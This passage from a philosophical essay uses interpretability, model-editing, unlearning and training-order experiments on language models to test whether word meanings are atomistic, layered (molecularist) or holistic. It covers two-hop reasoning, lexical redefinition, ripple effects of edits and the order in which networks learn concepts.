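| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% |

In several models, the bridge was readable about as often when the answer was wrong, so being able to read it isn't evidence that the model used it. A better test is to block attention between the end of the first hop and the last token of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Using this test and two ways of reading the activations, Biran and colleagues detected relevant information passing between these tokens in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

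They corrected the wrong answers by back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there. This supports their explanation that models often find the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. But they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs, so some corrections may have been due to chance.

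### How often models take a shortcut

A model may also have learned to associate the two ends of a question directly, without using the bridge. Biran and colleagues excluded questions that a model could still answer when part of the prompt was missing, for example when "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" was shortened to "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

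Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter filter. They kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and excluded questions whose answers a model could guess from the wording. They found that for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset, the starting entity and answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training collection.

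Under these conditions, the two best of 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions for which they knew both facts. These averages are misleading because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, such as the year of someone's birth. The two models scored about 6% on those questions but over 80% on questions with a country as the bridge, although the figure for countries is based on at most 166 questions. The Dallas question resembles the country questions, so it may be an unusually favourable example.

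The average success rate across models was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions. If models combine facts equally well in both sets, about two thirds of the correct answers in the easier set came from shortcuts or guesses. This estimate is indirect because nobody observed how the models reached each answer.

Newer models do better, but recalling both facts remains difficult. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode off. When the prompt stated both facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three models combined them every time. When the models had to recall the same kinds of facts, they succeeded in 37% to 64% of cases, although they knew each fact separately. With four facts to recall, they succeeded in at most 12% of cases. *Think Fast* (2026)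 reports that the best models can reliably follow five or six hops in a lookup task without writing out the steps.

A model can also answer correctly without a general ability to combine facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model that could recall 97% of the single facts answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. When the researchers added sentences that combined two facts about some of the people, their GPT-2 model's accuracy rose to as much as 76% for those people but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. They suspect that the models learned associations about particular people. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025)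 describes a single-layer model that answers new two-hop questions through a shortcut that imitates the two steps.

### Whether simpler concepts come in earlier network layers

In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick reported that BERT handles simpler linguistic properties in earlier network layers. Information about parts of speech tended to appear first, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing. This suggested that levels of concepts might correspond to network layers. But Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found that it didn't conclusively support this order. Lovering and Pavlick's layer-by-layer test of invented classes was also inconclusive.

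On two-hop questions, the bridge does become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer, on average. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge at about layer 8 and the final answer at about layer 17. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar transition in another model, where the bridge has a high probability by layer 5 and the probability of the final answer rises after that layer.

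In longer questions, concepts from later in the chain can become readable at earlier layers than those they depend on. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no such reversals with two hops but increasingly clear ones with three and four. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the researchers could read the final answer at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first bridge, at the name the question starts from, only at layer 5.6. Activations from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after they filtered out unreliable readings. They suggest that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, including some from further along the chain, and that later layers select among them. If so, the layer at which a concept first becomes readable does not reliably show even the order of computation.

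### Why a route is not an order of meaning

Even if a model reached "Austin" only through "Texas", that wouldn't show that the meaning of "Austin" depends on "Texas". The route explains how the model chooses which city to name. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the same route would lead to "Houston", but "Austin" would still name the same city.

The difference is even clearer in some of the questions with countries as bridges, which ask for the number that an international standard assigns to the country where a university is located. For the University of Tokyo, a model might first identify "Japan" and then use it to get 392, but you can understand the number 392 without knowing anything about Japan.

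A route can also reverse when the question changes. To complete "the state whose capital is Austin is", a model has to get from "Austin" to "Texas". If every route showed that one meaning depends on another, the two names would depend on each other, and so would any two things that questions can connect in both directions. Holism would then follow from the variety of questions people can ask.

We also can't expect a model to use different kinds of route for definitions and facts. Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that models learn definitions and causal relations in the same way, by picking up which changes to the preceding words affect the next one. If he is right, the route from "bachelor" to "unmarried" may look just like the route from "Dallas" to "Texas".

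A route would be better evidence of dependence if the model used it in many unrelated tasks. To test this for "apple" and "fruit", a researcher could write 30 tasks that involve apples without mentioning fruit, such as translating a recipe, judging whether a story makes sense, or predicting what happens to an apple left in the sun. For each task, they would predict how the answer should change, then replace the "fruit" part of the "apple" activation with the corresponding part of the "hammer" activation. If the predictions came true in 25 tasks, but in only three when the "orchard" part was replaced in a similar way, "fruit" would look much more like something the model needs to use "apple". "Texas" would probably do badly on this test, because a model can translate a sentence about Austin's airport without working out which state Austin is in.

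Models reuse some routes in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for arithmetic problems are also active in very different texts that require addition. But the models that Karmim and colleagues trained could combine facts about some people and not others, so a route found in one case may not exist in similar ones.

A route that appears in every task may still have nothing to do with meaning. A model probably registers that "apple" is a noun in almost every sentence, and replacing "noun" with "verb" might spoil its output every time. But a child can understand "apple" without knowing what a noun is. The tasks should therefore include questions that meet Cozzo's criterion for understanding "apple", and the swap should produce the specific mistakes the researcher predicted. For example, if replacing the "fruit" part of "apple" with the corresponding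 part of "hammer" makes the model expect an apple left in the sun to get hot but not to rot, that is better evidence of dependence than a garbled sentence.

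## Changing a meaning and measuring how far the change spreads

Swapping part of an activation changes a concept only while the model processes one text. A researcher can also redefine a word in the prompt, which affects everything the model writes next, or edit the model's parameters, which affects every later text. Both methods directly test holism, the view that changing one meaning changes all the others. If holism is right, a model given a new meaning for "apple" should answer differently about cider and, to some degree, about unrelated topics such as mortgages.

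### Changing a definition and changing a fact

Suppose a researcher tells a model that "apple" now means a kind of hat. This changes a definition, and a molecularist would expect the meaning of "cider" to change with it. If the researcher instead tells the model that apples now cost more than pineapples, this changes a fact, and "cider" should keep its meaning.

Holists deny that the line between the two is sharp. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "indivisible", and many scientists once took indivisibility to be part of what the word meant. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they went on calling them atoms, though they could have kept the definition and concluded that these things weren't atoms. A holist would say that nothing in the earlier use of the word settled which they should do, and that a definition is just a belief people are especially reluctant to give up. *Fundamental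 Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites Quine and Joseph Ullian's picture of a "web of beliefs", in which people may give up any belief, though core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones.

A tester can make both kinds of change and compare how far they spread. If changing "an apple is a fruit" alters many answers about cider and orchards, while changing the price of apples alters only answers about money, the model treats the two differently. If both changes spread equally far, the result supports the holist's doubt about the line between them.

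### A chain of invented words

The simplest test needs only a prompt. The researcher defines four invented words:

- A blick is a glass plate.
- A dax is a striped blick.
- A wug is a dax with a hole in it.
- A fep is a wooden chair.

The researcher then adds that a blick is now a woollen scarf and asks about all four words. The table shows the answers expected under each view if these words behaved like ordinary ones.

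| Question | Before the change | Atomism | Layers | Holism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a blick shatter if you drop it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does a wug shatter if you drop it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is a wug striped? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with altered confidence |
| Can a fep burn? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with altered confidence |

The researcher should record the probability of "yes" as well as the answer, because a holist may expect only a small shift for "fep". They should also redefine "wug" and ask about "blick". If the words form layers, the results for "blick" should not change, since "blick" doesn't depend on "wug".

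However, a model that keeps using "wug" for a plate hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The prompt introduced "dax" when "blick" still meant a plate, so a careful reader might keep the old meaning of "dax". Similarly, the meaning of "planetarium" didn't change when astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006. The researcher can avoid this problem by using two fresh prompts that differ only in the definition of "blick".

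Recent models would probably pass this version, since Detkov and colleagues found that three of them could always combine two facts stated in the prompt under invented names. But an atomist could attribute that result to reasoning from stated definitions, so the test mainly checks the questions and the scoring. The researcher should repeat it with several sets of invented words because, as *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) points out, these words are made up of tokens already in the model's vocabulary.

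### Overriding the meaning of a familiar word

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested whether a prompt can override a meaning a model has already learned. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one familiar word as another, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. For example, they might tell it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

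They then put one more sentence between the instruction and the question. The examples below apply their four conditions to the same instruction.

| Added sentence | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | Almost none |
| She put a stamp on the mouse. | The preference flips back to "mouse" |
| The mouse eats crumbs. | The preference flips back to "mouse" |
| She put a stamp on the letter. | "Letter" becomes less likely, but the preference doesn't flip |

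With the instruction, a single ordinary sentence about a mouse was enough to undo the redefinition, while the added sentences had little effect without it. Questions that test how far a redefinition spreads could therefore undo it if they use the redefined word, or the word it replaces, in the ordinary way. The researcher should check that the redefinition still holds after each question.

This experiment also renamed a concept without changing it. If "letter" means "mouse", cats should still chase the same animals. To change the concept, the researcher would have to alter what is true of mice, for example by defining a mouse as an animal that lives underwater.

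### Whether members inherit a category's properties

If "robin" depends on "bird", the properties a model assigns to birds should carry over to robins. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested this kind of inheritance in 22 models by introducing an invented word as a member of a familiar category. One pair of test inputs is "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" in place of "robin". A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability in the "robin" version. The test used 13,888 such pairs, all about animals.

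The models seemed to do well, but they could have passed by associating "robin" with "can fly" and ignoring the wug. Misra and colleagues therefore added a distracting sentence: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." To pass, a model had to give "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax. Performance fell sharply. Some of the larger models did worse than chance when the distracting sentence came just before the conclusion, so they tended to give the property to whichever new word came last. All 22 models are from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones can follow much longer chains of reasoning, but the distracting sentence is still a good control.

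Inheritance also depends on similarity. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) finds a strong correlation between similarity and property inheritance in four models. Similarity explains many of the cases where a model extends a property to something outside the category or fails to extend it to a member. The parts of the activations that control these inferences reflect both category membership and similarity. So a change to "bird" may reach "robin" because robins resemble typical birds. Testing "penguin" too, along with an animal that resembles birds without being one, such as "bat", would help to separate the effect of similarity from that of category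 membership.

In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), researchers train a model on sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", which link invented things to invented properties. The things belong to a hidden taxonomy, and those close together in it share more properties. No sentence names a category, so the model can't rely on category names. The researchers then give one thing a new property and test whether the model extends it to that thing's sibling more readily than it extends the properties of six things from other categories. They repeat the experiment with three vocabularies so that the result doesn't depend on particular invented words.

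### Editing a fact in the model's parameters

Model editing changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked whether such an edit also changes the model's answers about related facts that follow from the new one. If Messi joins a team in another country, he probably lives there. They called these further changes ripple effects.

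They collected 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, and wrote test questions no more than two steps from each edit. They counted only edits that succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows four of their six tests for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, with the average accuracy of three editing methods on GPT-2.

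| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new brother's sibling is Prince | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's brother | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Other descriptions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 14% | 38% | 39% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34% | 38% | 39% |

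The first row comes closest to a test of meaning, because someone who denies that siblings are siblings of each other doesn't understand the word. In the last row, GPT-2 lost more than 60% of the correct answers it should have kept about the same subject, so the edits often spread to the wrong facts. Averages over all six tests, which ranged from 38% to 66%, are a poor measure of spread, because the model can score well on two of the tests by not changing its answers.

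ROME did better on larger models, but stating the change in the prompt ("Imagine that ...") worked better still. On LLaMA 7B, prompting scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. So the model could often draw the right conclusion from a fact in the prompt when it couldn't from the same fact edited into its parameters. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that using more data for an edit can make the edited facts contradict the model's other knowledge.

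### Editing a definition

Giving Prince a new brother changes a fact about him but not the meaning of "brother". In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) replaced the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another concept, so that "publisher", for example, might mean "very tall building". They then asked the model whether things it had previously counted as publishers, such as Victoria University Press, still were. The next table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when both concepts came from the same broad category.

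| Method | Accuracy in predicting the new definition | Members whose classification changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 31% |
| Prompt | 89% | 4% |

Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the new definition, produced the sharpest contrast between the definitions the model wrote and how it classified things. When it wrote definitions freely, 366 were closer to the new version and only 71 to the old one, yet it still classified nearly everything as before. This result would be expected if the model's use of "publisher" never relied on the definition it can recite. That would fit Fodor's view that people don't use definitions when they process words. Another possibility is that the concept does have a definition, but the edit only taught the model a sentence and left the concept unchanged.

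ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the classifications, but some of these changes may come from general damage to the model. Wang and colleagues checked that the definitions of unrelated concepts mostly stayed the same, but a stricter control would test whether the members of those concepts also kept their classification. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) repeated the experiment with a series of ROME edits and also found that few members changed classification. The model's general abilities deteriorated faster than they did with edits to facts.

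One can also edit the category a model assigns to a subject, then ask the model about the subject's properties. *TAXI* (2024) does this for 164 subjects, for example by editing a model to treat a pitbull as a cat. The edit uses only the subject and its new category, so any change in the pitbull's properties must come from what the model already associates with cats.

There is some evidence that adding a feature to a concept affects only some of its other features. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) tests a method called REMEDI on features that people associate with 541 everyday concepts. When REMEDI added a feature such as "is used for chopping wood", features that often go with it became much more likely, while random, unrelated features hardly changed. This counts against the change spreading strongly and evenly to all features. But features can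 go together without depending on each other. For example, tools that chop wood also tend to have handles.

### Which other beliefs should change

To decide whether an edit has spread correctly, a researcher needs to know which answers should change. Hase and colleagues argue that this is often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else? If it learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the animal is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. If the moon were made of cheese, nobody could list everything else that would have to change.

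The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Someone who thinks footballers often commute across borders needn't change their mind about where Messi lives when he changes teams. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be reasonable.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the right answer is known. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about an imaginary world, in which some facts make others likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They compared the model with a statistical one that counts these connections and computes

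p(occupation) = sum over schools of p(occupation given school) × p(school).

Suppose 60% of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of everyone else. If an edit makes it 95% likely that Grace went to that school, the probability that she is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

After the edits, the model nearly always gave the new school. But when the most likely answer to a connected question should have changed too, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Disagreement about the right answer is unlikely to explain a rate this low. However, the model was small and had memorised more than 90% of its 100,000 facts, so it may have stored each person's occupation without any link to their school. The result also comes from a single editing method.

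A researcher can avoid much of the uncertainty about expected answers by testing consequences of definitions, such as whether a woollen scarf shatters. The researcher only needs to predict what people would ordinarily conclude, and can check that prediction by asking them. This is true even if, as a thorough holist would object, someone could keep any belief by giving up enough others.

### When a change fails to spread

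If an edit to "fruit" leaves "apple" unchanged, either "apple" doesn't depend on "fruit", or the edit changed how the model defines fruit when asked but not the concept itself. Hase and colleagues give reasons to suspect that the edit didn't change the concept. Training a model to predict text doesn't teach it to revise its beliefs, so a few more training steps on one sentence may not do so either. A model may also imitate many different authors, so an edit made without any context might affect its imitation of only some of them.

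| Check | If the concepts are independent | If the edit changed only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about "fruit" without prompting for its definition | The answers fit the new definition | The answers fit the old one |
| State the same change in the prompt | "Apple" stays the same | "Apple" changes |
| Edit a concept on which another is known to depend | The change spreads | It doesn't spread |
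| Use a different editing method | "Apple" still stays the same | "Apple" may change |

The first check matters most because it is the diagonal of the dependence matrix. If "fruit" now means a kind of tool, the model should expect to find fruit in a workshop, and this should hold across several kinds of text and in more than one language. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models would fail this check, since deciding what counts as a publisher is part of using the word. Their results therefore can't show that other concepts are independent of "publisher".

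The prompt check is weaker, because a model may reason from "fruit" to "apple" even if its learned concepts are independent. For the third check, the researcher can first train the model on invented words, but must make sure it hasn't memorised each word's properties separately.

The kind of error also helps show whether the concepts are independent. If they are, the model should keep its old answer about the related fact. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME for each of three models and found that the model kept its old answer in only 21% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or declined to answer. Because the model's response changed in most of these failures, most of them are not evidence of independence.

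### Plotting the effect against distance

A graph can show how quickly the effect of a change declines with distance from the edited concept. In the 14-word dictionary, the distance from one word to another is the fewest steps along the arrows that lead from defining words to the words they define. "Red" (dark colour) is one step from "dark", "apple" (red fruit) is two, and "banana" (yellow fruit) is three, through "colour" and "yellow". No path leads from "dark" to "fruit", so "fruit" belongs in a separate group.

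For each distance x, the researcher calculates

E(x) = average of (share of answers changed by the edit − share changed by a matched control).

The average includes all concepts at that distance, and the control is an equally large edit to an unrelated concept. The numbers below are invented.

| Steps from the edited concept | Decline | Sharp limit | Flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
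| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| No path | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

A decline could mean that dependence weakens with each step, or it could reflect similarity, since concepts that are close in the order also tend to be alike. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can change "apple" and plot the effect back on "red" and "dark". The curve should look much the same in both directions if similarity explains it, but the base concepts should hardly change if the concepts are layered.

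In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) plotted such curves for unlearning, which tries to make a model forget a subject. They tried eight methods of removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama3-8B-Instruct, then measured the effects with 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics at different distances from the target. All eight methods did the most damage near the target and less farther away, but some still considerably damaged the model's knowledge of distant topics.

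These curves can't show an order of dependence, because Rinberg and colleagues measured distance by the similarity of Wikipedia articles. By one version of this measure, the nearest neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album of the same name and, a little further away, the blood orange. The curves also differed between methods, but were nearly identical across four families of models when the method was the same. A curve from one method may therefore reflect the method more than the model's concepts. Researchers should draw conclusions only from features that the curves from several methods share.

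A molecularist would hope to find a sharp limit on how far the change spreads, but a model's limited ability to combine the facts it recalls could also produce one. If the limit disappears when the model may write out each step, it was a limit on reasoning. A sharp drop immediately after the edited concept suggests that the edit affected only certain wordings. Rinberg and colleagues found such a drop, with performance falling much further on the original test questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics.

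A flat line well above zero would support holism, unless the edit had damaged the model. To tell the two apart, the researcher can give "apple" two different new meanings, such as a hat and a river. If "mortgage" depends on "apple", the two edits should affect it in different ways, whereas general damage would probably look much the same both times. Subtracting the control's effect could also hide a flat line, so the researcher should plot the curve with and without the subtraction.

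A curve can also look irregular because the candidate order is wrong. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations among a model's internal representations, which may not match the relations people would draw. If so, a concept four steps away in a dictionary might change more than one a single step away. Comparing the curves for several candidate orders, including one based only on similarity, would show which best predicts how the change spreads.

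## Testing whether one concept must be learned before another

If "apple" depends on "fruit", a model should be unable to learn "apple" until it has learned "fruit". Researchers can check which concept the model learned first by studying checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They can also train a model on text that leaves out "fruit" and see whether it still learns "apple". Studying checkpoints takes much less compute but gives weaker evidence.

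### Whether holism allows gradual learning

Michael Dummett used language learning to argue against holism, the view that understanding any word requires understanding all the others. If holism were true, a child who had picked up 50 words of English would understand none of them, and she would have to go from understanding nothing to understanding everything in a single step. Since children learn language bit by bit, Dummett concluded that meanings can't be interdependent in this way.

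A holist can reply that the child has a complete small language of her own, not an incomplete version of English, and that this language changes whenever she learns a word. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the child's words mean something different from her parents' words, it is hard to explain how they communicate.

Jönsson (2014) argues in *Semantic Holism and Language Learning* that holism makes learning easier. If meanings constrain each other, someone who knows a few of them can rule out possibilities for the rest. For example, three words with three possible meanings can be interpreted in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways if any word can have any meaning, but in only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways if no two words can share a meaning. In one of Jönsson's models, the learner tries one interpretation of the whole language at a time, so this constraint would reduce the maximum number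 of attempts from 27 to 6.

Jönsson counts the rule that no two words share a meaning as a form of holism. Dummett objects to a different form, on which understanding one word requires understanding all the others. Under Jönsson's rule, a child who knows that "dog" and "cat" mean different things has fewer possible meanings to consider for "dog", but she could understand "dog" without ever hearing of cats. Jönsson mostly sets aside claims about what a person must understand first, so his argument does not answer Dummett's objection.

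For a network in training, the views suggest different results.

| View | When the network learns each concept | Effect of withholding one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Atomism | At different times, depending on the data | The others develop as usual |
| Molecularism | Base concepts no later than the concepts that depend on them | A few others develop late or not at all |
| Holism, as Dummett describes it | All at once | No others develop |
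| Holism, as Jönsson describes it | Faster and faster, as each concept narrows the options for the rest | The others need more data |

Networks don't learn all their concepts at once, but that doesn't refute a holist who thinks the network has a different complete language at each checkpoint, because this holist would also expect scores to rise gradually. Faster learning later in training isn't good evidence for Jönsson's view either, because a network that has learned some grammar will probably learn most words more quickly.

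### Why broad distinctions can come first

Networks often learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. This could be because narrower concepts depend on broader ones, but *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) offers a different explanation. It studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties by multiplying the input by one table of numbers and the result by another. This is called a deep linear network, deep because it has more than one table and linear because it only multiplies and adds.

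They divided the training data into patterns, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties. A pattern of strength s takes the time

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to reach nearly its full strength in the network. Here ε is the small strength at which every pattern starts, and τ depends on the learning rate. Stronger patterns take less time.

The following data are adapted from their example.

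| | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can measure the strength of the distinction between animals and plants by giving each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½, then adding up, for each property, the weights of the items that have it. This gives the vector (1, −1, ½, ½, −½, −½), and the strength is its length, √3 or about 1.73. To compare the canary with the salmon, we use weights of 0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0. (In both cases, the squares of the weights add up to 1.) This gives (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), so the strength is 1.

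If ε is 0.01, the network learns to tell animals from plants by about 2.98τ and to tell the canary from the salmon by about 4.61τ. It learns the broad distinction first because that distinction helps predict all six properties, while the narrow one helps predict only two.

But the narrow distinction doesn't depend on the broad one. Each pattern grows according to its own equation, which doesn't include the strength of any other pattern. If we delete "moves" and "has roots" from the data, the two animals share nothing that sets them apart from the plants. The distinction between the canary and the salmon still has a strength of 1, and the network still learns it by 4.61τ.

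The order also depends on the network. A network with a single table of numbers learns both distinctions at about the same time, because its learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which is 5.15τ for the broad distinction and 4.61τ for the narrow one. Saxe and colleagues show that a deep network can learn narrower categories first if they contrast strongly enough with each other in the data, as they would if canaries and salmon had opposite values on many properties. They suggest that a similar effect might explain why people learn names like "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin".

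The example also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a single question. After the network has learned to tell animals from plants, but before it can tell the canary from the salmon, it predicts "flies" with a value of about ½ for both animals. Its answer about whether salmon fly therefore gets worse before it gets better.

### Changing the order by changing the data

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that the data can determine the order in which a model learns concepts. They trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, then asked for small blue circles. The generators learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was increased, and size faster when the difference between large and small was increased. Either concept could be learned first, although neither depends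 on the other.

When a concept appears also depends on how one tests for it. In some runs, the generator produced small blue circles from an ordinary prompt after about 8,000 training steps, while in others it never did. But in every run it could produce them after about 6,000 steps if the researchers adjusted its internal representation or exaggerated the colour in the prompt. Likewise, a checkpoint that fails questions about "fruit" may still have a concept of fruit.

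In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small language model on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, it quickly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities, including combinations it had never seen.

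The second stage began just as the model's grammar reached its peak, which suggests it needed the grammar first. Confirming this would require training a model on the same words without the grammar. The evidence is better for the second and third stages. When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties to the language, the model took longer to learn the descriptions but learned the verbs as quickly as before. So learning the verbs doesn't seem to require the descriptions.

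One explanation of how the model handles unseen combinations uses percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into large clusters. Suppose the text contains "man" with "walk", "man" with "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk". Since men and lawyers both walk, a model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. If a class has E entities and K properties, a large cluster starts to form when the text contains about √(E × K) of the possible pairs. For a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 402 pairs out of 162,000.

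Many combinations can therefore become learnable at around the same time, which looks like a small version of the sudden step that Dummett thought holism required. But such links, like the chain from "squirrel" to "Australia", don't show that one concept depends on another.

### What checkpoints of language models add

Checkpoints from larger language models show that they learn tasks in a fairly regular order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines changing the verb form with putting it in capitals. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the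 composite task no earlier than its parts.

Some of this follows from how the researchers measured learning. They counted a task as learned when accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. If a model gets each of two parts right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get the composite right only about 72% of the time. The composite will then pass the threshold later, even if the model began to learn all three tasks at the same time. When the researchers instead set the threshold relative to each model's own best score, the order was much less consistent across models.

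The exceptions are more informative. In 19 cases the composite task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. A model that passes a composite task before either part probably didn't need to master the parts separately, and may have learned the combination directly.

Agreement between models on the order in which they learn concepts is also weak evidence of dependence. Different collections of English text share many patterns, and according to Saxe and colleagues' theory, similar patterns would produce a similar learning order.

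In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the idea that a model learns a concept at one particular time. They followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a probe could read each concept and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the concept's directions. They corrected both measures for the results expected from a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

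For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score was improving fastest. For some concepts, sensitivity rose again later, whereas the probe's score rose once and then levelled off. The two measures could therefore put the same two concepts in opposite orders.

Concepts can also keep changing after a model does well on them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to compare features across Pythia checkpoints. Some features first detected particular tokens and later a broader group, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off. The narrower feature came first here, unlike in the animals and plants example.

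### Adding text about another skill

Researchers can change what a model learns from instead of watching the order in which it learns. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) call one skill a prerequisite of another if a model needs no more data to learn the second skill from an equal mixture of both than from the second alone. This condition is demanding because only half the mixture is about the second skill.

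In one experiment, a model with 125 million parameters had to follow chains of statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y" and give the value of the third letter. Training on an equal mixture of questions about the first, second and third letters took 35.9% fewer steps than training on the third alone. Only a third of the mixture was about the third letter, so the model needed about 21% as many third-letter examples. Working out the third letter requires working out the first two, so one would expect this result if one skill depends on another.

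But practice with one skill can also help with another that doesn't depend on it. The same model learned to give the last digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when half its examples asked for the tens digit instead, even though finding the last digit doesn't require the tens digit. The two skills involve similar operations, which may be why practice with one helps with the other. If text about "fruit" speeds up the learning of "apple", the reason may be similar.

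Chen and colleagues also estimated which skills help which others in three datasets. They found 97.4% of the possible links when they grouped a set of instructions by type, 3.9% when they grouped legal texts by source, and 42.7% when they grouped a collection of language tasks by category. The choice of groups can affect these figures, which might otherwise seem to support holism, atomism and something in between, respectively. Chen and colleagues point out that dividing a dataset at random makes every group help every other, because all the groups contain the same mixture of skills, so a full set of links may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong groups.

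### Withholding the base concept

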